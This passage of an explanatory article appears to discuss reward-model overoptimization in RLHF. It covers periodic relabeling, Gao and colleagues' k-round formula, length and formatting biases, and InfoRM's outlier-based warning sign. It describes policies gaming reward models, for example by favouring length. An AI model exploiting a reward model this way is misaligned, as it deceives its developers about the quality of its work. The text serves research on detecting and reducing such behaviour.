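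Such labels are also more informative. In the example where the reward is quality plus 0.2 × length, the reward model misranks about 63 of every 1,000 pairs in the original data. Once the policy varies length five times as widely, the reward model misranks 250 of every 1,000. Each batch of new labels then contains four times as many corrections, nearly all of them about length.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers split training into k rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh labels before each, the final gold score is

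R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The gain from k rounds over a single round is b·d·log k. Four rounds add 1.39·b·d, and doubling that gain takes sixteen rounds. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the team did not test. Fresh labels also do not change a, so they don't help with the part of the problem that comes from noise.

The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found may not apply to data collected this way, because their proof assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowledge of the rewards, and their experiments used pairs from the starting policy. They leave data collection that adapts to earlier results for future work.

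Sampling new responses without labeling them does not have the same benefit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, methods that kept sampling from the policy without updating the reward model amplified the reward model's formatting bias.

Developers also need to know when to collect labels. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a warning sign in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a representation that keeps only what helps predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses in this representation. Miao and colleagues therefore track the share of the policy's responses that are statistical outliers, and suggest stopping training when it rises. The compression is a doubtful remedy for bias,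 because length helps predict preferences and may therefore be kept. But the warning sign needs no new human labels or list of known biases.

New labels can only bring the reward model closer to the annotators' preferences. If annotators favor length for its own sake, they will also favor longer answers from the policy, and the retrained reward model will learn that preference again. This problem can't appear in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because their gold model is correct by definition.
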